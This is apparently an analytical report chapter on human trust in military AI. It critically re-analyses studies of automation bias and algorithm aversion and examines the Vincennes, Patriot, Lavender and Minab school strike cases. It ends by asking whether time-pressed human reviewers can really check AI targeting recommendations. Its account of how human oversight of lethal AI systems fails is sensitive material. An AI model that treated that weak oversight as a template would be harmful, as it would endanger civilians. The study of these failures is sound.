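People with a moderate background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn's model puts their chance of switching at 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people too ready to believe AI. But their main measure counts every switch, whether it corrected a mistake or created one, so it shows how much people relied on AI, not whether they relied on it too much. The lower figure for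 people with the most background also depends on few participants, since three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). (Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the analysis of Tesla and Airbus described earlier.) They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the original survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

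The researchers could see reasons for either result. Officers who expect to fight at high speed might lean on a machine that promises accuracy, or their training in technology and decision-making might make them more careful. To find out, they looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
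| Switched to the AI's wrong answer ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The evidence supports the first conclusion well, but the second probably results from how they counted.

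### Who counts as averse?

Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible versions of a round included AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with advice. The table has 516, which is nearly all of them. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those rounds and agreed with it in the rest.

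This makes the figures for automation bias too low. The AI was wrong in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds and 796 of the public's. Cadets switched to its wrong answer in about 8% of those rounds, and the public in about 18%. A separate analysis by Kahn and colleagues of only the rounds with wrong advice gives almost the same rates (8.3% and 18.2%). Cadets still made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

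The effect on algorithm aversion is more serious. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 "averse" responses would mean that cadets turned down 89% of its good advice. More likely, most of those responses came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, and Schemmer and colleagues' ratios leave such cases out.

The published figures allow a rough correction. Cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%. If they did equally well in the test, the two errors look like this:

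| Estimated | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice after a right first answer | 20 of 199 (10%) | 143 of 414 (35%) |
| Rejected right advice after a wrong first answer | 30 of 59 (51%) | 304 of 382 (80%) |

On these estimates, cadets were better than the public at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. However, the second row depends heavily on how accurate people are assumed to have been in the test rounds. The practice rounds had no time limit, so cadets may have done worse in the test. If they were right in only 60% of the test rounds, they rejected 72% of the good advice that contradicted them. The public's figures are also odd, because they imply that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. If the public improved on their practice score and got 65% right in the test, they would have followed 28% of each.

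So the study is not good evidence that West Point cadets are as averse to AI as the public. It also can't support the researchers' claim that both groups reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, because the count of rejections includes everyone who was right from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The researchers could settle the matter by publishing the results for each combination of right or wrong first answer and right or wrong advice.

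### Were the cadets well trained or just better at the task?

The AI in this experiment was right half the time, no better than chance, and nobody told the participants. By the earlier formula for disagreements, a cadet who is right 77% of the time should never defer to such an AI, because it would be right in only 23% of their disagreements. Someone who is right 52% of the time would lose almost no accuracy by deferring. Cadets may therefore have followed wrong advice less often simply because they were better at identifying aircraft.

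The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment can't remove all of the difference in skill.

The members of the public may also not have tried very hard. They got 52% of the practice aircraft right with no time limit, when guessing would have got half. People who click through a survey quickly may change answers for no reason. The cadets took part through their course and expected to use this kind of technology in their careers, so they had more reason to pay attention.

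The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task requires no knowledge of technology and most people's understanding of AI has not changed much. Both groups saw the same aircraft, but the words "AI algorithm" may have meant something different to the cadets, since by 2025 many young people had used chatbots and caught them making mistakes. Testing civilian students in the same year as cadets would show how much of the difference comes from West Point.

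Still, one result suggests good judgement among the cadets. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when it was still in testing (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Testing did not make the advice better in this experiment, but a real crew should care whether anyone has tested its system. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. The study's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves.

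Cadets and the public scored about the same on the study's index of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but their opinions differed. Cadets were more excited about AI, yet more of them disagreed than agreed that it is generally more accurate than people. Among the public, those who agreed clearly outnumbered those who disagreed.

### Preferring a human source

Israeli soldiers seem more reluctant than the cadets to act on AI advice, at least when deciding whether to approve a strike. For *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with it. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

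In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers supplied more detail about the information. Shereshevsky adds that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

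The researchers reasonably call the preference for human sources algorithm aversion, but the preference doesn't show that anyone rejected correct advice. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 strikes when a human recommends them and 60 of the same 100 when an AI does. The officers relied too little on the AI if the ten extra refusals spared enemy rocket launchers. But if those strikes would have hit family homes, the officers were right to refuse them, and the mistake was approving them when a human recommended them.

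A preference for human advice also does not rule out automation bias. Officers could approve too many strikes whether AI or a human recommends them, and still approve more of the human's. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes the project, examines which source officers defer to more, which is a separate question from whether either source deserves that much deference.

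The preference for human advice may have been stronger when many bystanders were at risk even if trust in AI stayed the same. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's targets are genuine 85% of the time and an AI's 80%, and that a strike harms bystanders whether or not the target is genuine. Leaving the legal tests aside, the strike is worth making if the probability that the target is genuine is higher than the harm to bystanders divided by the value of hitting a genuine target. If the harm is a fifth of that value, the threshold is 20% and the officer approves both strikes. If it is five sixths, the threshold is 83% and the officer approves only the human's. The officer trusts the AI equally in both cases, but the small difference between the sources changes the decision only when the harm is greater.

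This could also explain why more detail closed the gap. An officer who can see the intelligence behind a recommendation can judge that intelligence, rather than having to rely on where the recommendation came from. According to the abstract, the added information led to more thoughtful evaluation. But the gap in approval rates can close because officers approve more strikes recommended by AI or fewer recommended by humans, and neither change guarantees better decisions. In the earlier experiments on transparency, extra detail did not reliably help people reject wrong advice.

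Even if officers approve a smaller share of the targets AI finds, they may authorise many more strikes because it finds so many more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 70% of the human-led process's targets and 60% of the AI's, they would authorise 70 strikes a year without the AI and nearly 11,000 with it.

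### What officers say they would trust

American officers say they would trust a military AI more if it were accurate, stayed under some human control and was not used to kill. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and academic, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for senior command. He showed each officer nine imaginary AI systems in a large war (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). He randomly varied nine features, including accuracy, purpose, human control, civilian deaths and the number of soldiers saved, to estimate the effect of each separately.

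On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), officers' trust averaged 0.59 for systems with moderate precision, 0.62 for those with substantial precision and 0.70 for those with maximum precision. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) than for strikes. They also preferred systems that operated under international rules.

Officers' trust rises with accuracy, which is reassuring, but the increase from moderate to maximum precision is less than half a step on the original five-point scale. The survey also doesn't show whether 0.59 is too high, because "moderate precision" isn't an error rate. In Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, one officer wants accuracy above 95% from strike systems that have no human to hold accountable. By that standard, the battery's AI would fall just short on missiles and far short on drones.

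Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, and the article presents their answers as evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust AI automatically. But the officers' average ratings were on the trusting side of the scale at all three levels of precision. The survey drew nearly 100 usable responses from officers who were easy to reach, and none of them had to act on AI advice. Before rating each system, they also read how many civilians it had killed, which an operator cannot know before firing.

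Younger people may be less demanding. In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point cadets' caution about wrong advice on aircraft, because a cadet may accept an imperfect system in principle and still reject its advice when a wing is visibly the wrong shape.

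### Trainees who ignored the labels

Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored an AI's labels altogether. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put 81 trainees in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues at a checkpoint 500 metres away. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached carrying a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainee either clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

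Some clips had labels like those of a commercial AI system that identifies objects on a screen. The labels were right in some clips and wrong in others. In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The labels still made no significant difference:

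| Right decisions | Right label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Blurred footage | 69% | 67% | 72% |

The trainees needed help. One harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, and most trainees shot the person holding it. For a wrongly labeled person in military clothing, the researchers' model gives trainees a 94% chance of deciding correctly if the person carried a rifle and a 32% chance if the person carried the camera. In the blurred clips, the chance with the camera was about 20%. Trainees were very confident even when they were wrong.

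Trainees who ignored the AI's labels acted sensibly, because the labels were wrong about as often as they were right. Their behavior can look at first like serious under-reliance, since a correct label on the camera could have prevented a killing. Many reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. That would be an overreaction to a system that is right 95% of the time, but these trainees were about to see several more mistakes.

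In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The briefing had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and people may prefer what they can see to a machine's advice. The trainees said they watched body language, which they thought an AI would struggle to interpret.

The experiment was also too small to show that labels have no effect. With about 216 clear clips for each kind of label, it could have missed an improvement of up to ten percentage points in decisions made with right labels rather than wrong ones. The statistical model also treated a label's effect as the same whatever the person was carrying, so it could have missed a benefit that occurred only when the person carried the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend making the AI right 80% of the time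 in future tests, which would give trainees a reason to use the labels and make ignoring them a mistake.

### Medics and an AI that shares their priorities

Triage is harder to score because medics can disagree about the right decision. If two wounded soldiers arrive together, one close to death and the other less badly hurt but much more likely to survive if treated now, some medics would treat the first and others the second. DARPA's In the Moment programme investigates whether medics will delegate such choices to an AI that shares their priorities.

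Turek (2024), of DARPA, describes a score for how closely an AI matches trusted humans, which the agency's programme hopes to use as a basis for appropriate trust. In an American trial, 64 military medical staff gave the AI higher trust ratings the more closely its decisions matched their own priorities.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025 at sites including a barracks in Colchester and the Brize Norton air base, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reports that the medics learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with AI. Researchers were still analysing the results in April 2026.

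The British trial hid the AI's involvement, so medics reacted to its decisions and not to the idea of a machine making them. The Israeli experiments told participants whether the recommendation came from a human or an AI. A medic who was happy to delegate to an unnamed colleague in the British trial might therefore refuse if told that the colleague was software.

Shared priorities are also only part of what makes an AI trustworthy. Lee and See distinguish a system's purpose, which covers its priorities, from its performance, which covers how often it is right. An AI may follow the medic's rule that the soldier with the best chance of survival should go first, but misjudge which soldier that is. A high score for shared priorities could even make the medic less likely to check the AI's advice.

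### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once the studies are set beside what each one compared:

| Study | Decision | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| West Point | Identify an aircraft in ten or seven seconds | Answers before and after right or wrong advice |
| Israel | Approve or refuse a strike | Approval of human and AI sources |
| US war colleges | None, only a trust rating | Ratings of imaginary systems |
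| Australia | Shoot or hold fire within about 20 seconds | Decisions with right, wrong and no labels |
| Triage trials | Delegate medical choices | Willingness to trust AIs with different priorities |

Only the experiments with American cadets and Australian trainees used advice that the researchers had classified as right or wrong, and in both the advice was no better than chance. These experiments can show that soldiers follow bad advice, as the cadets sometimes did, but they are poorly suited to finding under-reliance, because ignoring a useless adviser isn't a mistake. The Israeli study found a preference between sources, and Lushenko's officers described what they would like a system to be.

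The tasks also differed in how much people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees watched a person walk towards their colleagues, and the cadets could compare a wing with a guide. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden. The Australian trainees who watched blurred clips were more likely to say that correct labels had helped them, though their decisions showed no clear effect. An operator at the battery sees a radar track instead of a wing or a face, so has less to check the AI's label against than either group had.

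The time available varied between studies. The cadets had seconds, while several Australians complained that their clips were too long. Laboratory work on deadlines suggests that people with less time to look for themselves may have more reason to take advice. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found reluctance, but according to press reports, operators in Gaza approved AI-recommended targets in as little as 20 seconds. Officers who know they are being studied may take more care than officers working through a long list of targets during a war.

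Nobody in these experiments could kill anyone or lose a colleague. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft lost nothing, and an Australian who shot the person with the camera went on to the next clip. Real danger might make soldiers more careful with AI or more eager for its help, probably depending on which mistake they fear most. An officer who refuses a doubtful strike can often ask for more intelligence and look again the next day, but if an air-defence operator refuses to fire at a missile, it hits the city within minutes. The Israeli officers' reluctance to approve strikes is therefore weak evidence that an air-defence crew would hold its fire.

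## What part did misplaced trust play in wartime errors?

Soldiers' excessive trust in machines fits well as an explanation for why American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. It partly fits an American strike on a school in Iran, but it hardly fits the case of an American cruiser that shot down an airliner in 1988. People often cite all three cases, along with Israel's bombing of Gaza, as examples of such misplaced trust.

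### The *Vincennes* and the climbing airliner

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner was 27 minutes late, and its route to Dubai took it towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

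The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, recorded the airliner climbing through about 12,000 feet, but crew members told the captain the plane was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. They also believed it had sent a military identification code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, but the ship's recordings contained only the type of code airliners send. According to the inquiry, the operator who checked the code had left the equipment aimed at the airport as the airliner flew away, so it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

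Kahn and colleagues, in their analysis of automation bias, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The inquiry supports only the claim that it was identified as climbing. Aegis could measure an aircraft's height and speed but could not recognise its type. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, pointed out in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so. If the screen had labelled the aircraft "civilian", the crew would have had to overrule the machine to fire. Instead, it showed figures from which they had to work out what the aircraft was.

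The displays made it harder than necessary to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain and his senior officers watched large screens that showed each aircraft's position and heading, but not its height. The height appeared as a number on small screens at individual consoles. An operator had to remember the number and compare it with a later one while the ship was turning hard and firing its guns. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show this information on the large screens.

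The way the system numbered aircraft may have added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* and a nearby frigate had each given the airliner a number. The system kept the frigate's number, and the other soon went to a distant aircraft that was descending. Fisher and Kingma discussed this in a 2001 paper on data quality. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's height, which could explain why several people remembered a descent. This explanation remains a conjecture, and the inquiry gave a different one.

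The inquiry put more weight on stress and expectation. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. After someone called out "F-14", the crew seem to have taken later reports as confirmation. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it could not receive.

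Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one of bias against automation. The inquiry partly supports this, since it concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's own data. But there is little sign that anyone disbelieved the system. The crew thought they were reporting what it showed, and the one reading they trusted far too much, the F-14 code, also came from a machine. Telling them to trust Aegis more would not have helped an operator who thought it showed a descent, though an arrow pointing up might have.

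### Two friendly jets and the Patriot

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew in Kuwait saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, so they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base, and both of its crew died. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide.

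The board thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the Patriot's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The crew had trained on generic threats and had little preparation for false alarms. Their battery was working alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, and they could not easily check the label against anyone else's radar picture.

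Ten days later, a Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, but had left the system in automatic mode. When a missile seemed to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready as a precaution, and the system fired by itself. If so, the officer had misunderstood what the system would do once the launchers were ready, rather than accepted a bad recommendation from it.

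Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot and Aegis, which have very similar settings. In both, people can identify aircraft themselves or let the system do it. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out the threats and a person fires. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves so little time. The Navy preferred to have several trained sailors identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could have done it alone.

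The Army and Navy also trained their crews differently. Critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. The Navy taught its crews that their equipment could fail, but this did not always make them more cautious. Under a 1991 Navy manual, crews had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they did not receive the right identification signal. A Navy crew that followed this rule could also have shot down the Tornado.

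Kahn and colleagues also trace the Army crews' confidence to the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, but that record was weaker than it seemed. In 1992, the US General Accounting Office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of the engagements. Even a perfect record of hitting missiles would not have shown how well the Patriot could tell a missile from a jet, which the crews of 2003 needed to know.

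They also needed to know how rare missiles were. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missile labels alongside the nine true ones, and nearly a third of the labels would have been wrong.

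This is the clearest case of over-reliance among the four, but it is hard to blame the operators of the battery that shot down the Tornado. They had one minute to decide, good reason to think they were about to die, and no evidence beyond the system's label and a missing signal. Firing may have been a reasonable choice. The Army had far longer to decide how broad the labelling rules should be, whether to train crews on false alarms, and whether to send a battery to war without its communications equipment.

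The comparison with the Navy doesn't show which approach is safer. Each led to at least one disaster, and nobody has published how many times each service's crews correctly held fire.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for killing. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that Lavender rated residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. After staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% correct, commanders allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind them.

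One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to the sources, the main check was whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in these roles.

The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because the army has not released records of how long officers took or what they looked at. Officers who approved names in 20 seconds were either breaking the rules the army describes or, if the sources are right, doing what their commanders wanted.

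If the sources are right, haste was probably a smaller problem than the error rate that commanders had accepted. With 37,000 names, an error rate of 10% means 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that each target was male would catch very few of them. Extra time would have helped only if officers had used it to look at evidence that could expose a mistake, such as the person's file, rather than at Lavender's rating. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, or someone who had been given a militant's old phone. Ten minutes spent reading the file might have revealed such mistakes.

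The commanders' trust may even have been fairly well calibrated. They had an estimate of how often the system was wrong and accepted that error rate, which meant deciding how many mistaken killings to tolerate. The 90% figure was an average, and people just above the cut-off would have been less certain targets than those near 100. The sources said that commanders lowered the cut-off when they wanted more targets. The figure also depended on the army's own definition of a militant, and a broad definition would have made the system look more accurate.

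The decision about how many civilians a strike could kill may have mattered even more. According to the sources, early in the war the army allowed each strike on a junior militant to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. If it carried out 100 such strikes with a 10% error rate, it would have aimed at the wrong person ten times, but the rule would have permitted at least 1,500 bystander deaths. Actual deaths could have been far below this limit. Even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate and an officer had studied every name for an hour, the limit would have been the same.

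### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during morning lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports three impacts. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, and the second hit that room. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg, instead reports two missiles.

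The death tolls differ as well. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian authorities told *The New York Times* that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026). Minab's prosecutor put the total at 156, including 120 pupils, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The US government has not confirmed a figure.

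This case differs from the others in how much time there was to prevent the mistake:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence and new entrances separate the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval base |
| 2018 | Satellite images show bright walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the main targeting database |
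| February 2026 | The database still lists the building as military, and staff load the site into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The first warning was therefore about seven years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that people reviewed the building several times after the analyst's note, but nobody updated the database. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a Reuters finding that the school could be found in Iranian business listings.

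In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed a second warning: alerts, in the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets, that information needed to be rechecked. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises the report. Much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and fixed sites, such as the one in Minab, last. Two of CNN's sources said that the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets. A Bulgarian account of the same report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that the platform required a senior officer's approval to put a site on the strike list.

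On this account, the machine's alerts were correct and commanders disregarded them. That is under-reliance as defined so far, but it doesn't seem to have come from disbelief, since the commanders apparently had no reason to think the alerts were mistaken. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that one source told CNN, "It was obviously old info." The commanders may have thought that acting on the alerts would take too long, or that an old record was probably still accurate.

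An alert is easy to dismiss if most targets on the list have one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets had alerts and only three of the 600 had become civilian sites. A commander who ignored every alert would be right 99.5% of the time. But if an analyst needed half an hour to compare old and new images of each site, checking all 600 would take 300 hours, or about a day's work for 40 people. The United States chose when to start the war, so it had far more room to wait a day than an operator has to wait when a missile is forty seconds away.

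#### What did Maven do?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation also described over-reliance to Bloomberg. They said some staff at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why the staff expected this. Palantir, which makes the software, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

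If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by assuming from the lack of a warning that a person or machine had checked. A missing warning is evidence only if the system would have warned them about a problem. If Maven was not looking for old data at all, the lack of a flag was no evidence that a target's data was current.

One report describes ignored alerts, and the other describes staff waiting for alerts that never came. Both could be accurate, since they may concern different people using different software. A commander could have dismissed the warnings in the target-development platform, and someone later in the process could then have seen an entry without warnings in Maven and assumed that it had passed a check. Neither report establishes that this happened, but it would explain how people handling the same target could have relied too little on one system and too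 much on another.

It is still unknown whether AI chose the school. According to Bloomberg, staff entered the site into Maven with its incorrect military label, and it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. An AI model may have ranked it highly, ordinary software may have sorted the list by criteria people had set, or staff may have picked it with Maven's help. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but this doesn't show that the school was one of them.

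In March, Albergotti's sources dismissed the AI explanation and blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that the base at Minab would already have been on the list. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or searching the web. This is plausible, and Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added a feature that reviews the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies. But Albergotti's article came six months before Bloomberg reported what staff expected from Maven. Even if people were responsible for the wrong label, staff could still have missed it because they trusted the software too much.

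Just Security raises a related concern, that software could have made an old mistake look like a new finding. Passing through Maven did not make the base's old label more reliable, but an officer who saw it on a ranked list, beside targets that analysts had just checked, could easily have thought it did. Similarly, the report on the Chinese ship seemed more credible than it deserved to because of its format.

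#### What the investigations have found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that US forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without sufficiently verifying it. It said that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were reckless, not just negligent. If there was a tip about a commander, the old database entry was not the only reason for the strike. The tip may also have made the entry look more believable, as "F-14" did on the *Vincennes*.

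Staff cuts removed another possible check. Bloomberg reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and an official told CNN that it had since been delayed by further examination of failures going back years. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to wait until after the midterm elections at the earliest. They had not published it by 27 November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). So the best evidence about what staff believed comes from anonymous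 officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to commanders, contractors or software.

The secrecy also affects the people still choosing targets. CNN's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews, although this information could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the war continued.

### Sorting the causes

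The four cases involve different mixtures of trust, bad data and orders:

| | Over-reliance on a machine | Disbelief of a machine | Stale data | Command pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Minor: one reading from the wrong aircraft | Weak evidence: the crew misread the display | None | Little: the captain decided during a battle |
| Patriot | Strong evidence, especially for the Tornado | None | None | Indirect, through default settings and training |
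| Gaza | Reported by officers, denied by the army | None | Some: targets had sometimes left home before the bomb hit | Strong, if the officers are right |
| Minab | Reported for some staff | Alerts ignored, but apparently not disbelieved | Strong evidence | Strong, according to CNN's sources |

One way to check these labels is to ask what would have happened if only the operators' trust in the machine had been different. A more sceptical Patriot crew might have waited a few more seconds and spared the Tornado, but it would also have been slower to fire at a real missile. On the *Vincennes*, more trust in Aegis would have helped only if the crew had read its figures correctly. In Gaza, an officer who doubted Lavender would still have been under orders to accept its list.

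Whether misplaced trust played a part at Minab depends on which machine is meant. Staff who doubted Maven would still have had to look at a recent image to discover the school. The commanders only needed to follow the alerts, which required no doubt.

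## Can a person with little time be a real check on the machine?

By one account, a senior officer had to approve every site on the list that included the school in Minab, and Israeli officers reportedly approved each name that Lavender produced. Such approval is a check on the machine only if the person giving it can notice a mistake and stop it. That person needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the machine, the skill to judge it, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

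### How approval can exist without a check

An officer with twenty seconds to check a name from Lavender could confirm that the target was a man, but could not read the file that might have shown he was a policeman. More time doesn't help someone who has no other evidence to check. The commanders who nearly had a Chinese ship boarded had much longer, but their evidence was a report built on a chatbot's answer, and they would have learned nothing new by rereading it. People can also lack the skill to judge evidence in plain sight, as when most of the Australian trainees shot a person holding an odd-looking camera. And if the sources in Gaza are right, even an officer with the time, the file and the skill would still have been under orders to accept the list.

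Penalties are harder for an outsider to see. Under the earlier formula, an operator who thinks both possible mistakes are equally bad should fire when the aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile. If wrongly holding fire would also end the operator's career, and the operator considers that as bad as missing a hostile aircraft, the threshold drops from 50% to 33%. The operator will then fire at some aircraft that are probably harmless, although the log will record each decision as freely made.

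Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false. Petrov met most of the conditions for being a real check. He had several minutes, no ground radar had confirmed the launch, and he knew enough about the system and American strategy to doubt that a war would start with a handful of missiles. He could report a false alarm on his own authority. However, he had little protection for doing so, and later said that his superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork.

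A reviewer can stop an error only when all five conditions hold, so a small shortfall in each can leave most errors uncaught. Suppose each condition holds in 80% of the cases where the machine is wrong, independently of the others. The reviewer then stops 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the machine's errors. Unlimited time raises this only to 41%, because the other four conditions can still fail. If the conditions tend to fail in the same cases, the reviewer stops more errors, but at most 80%. If any one condition never holds, the reviewer stops no errors.

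### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). A single reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds per target. Twenty reviewers working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target, or 14 if only ten were on duty at a time.

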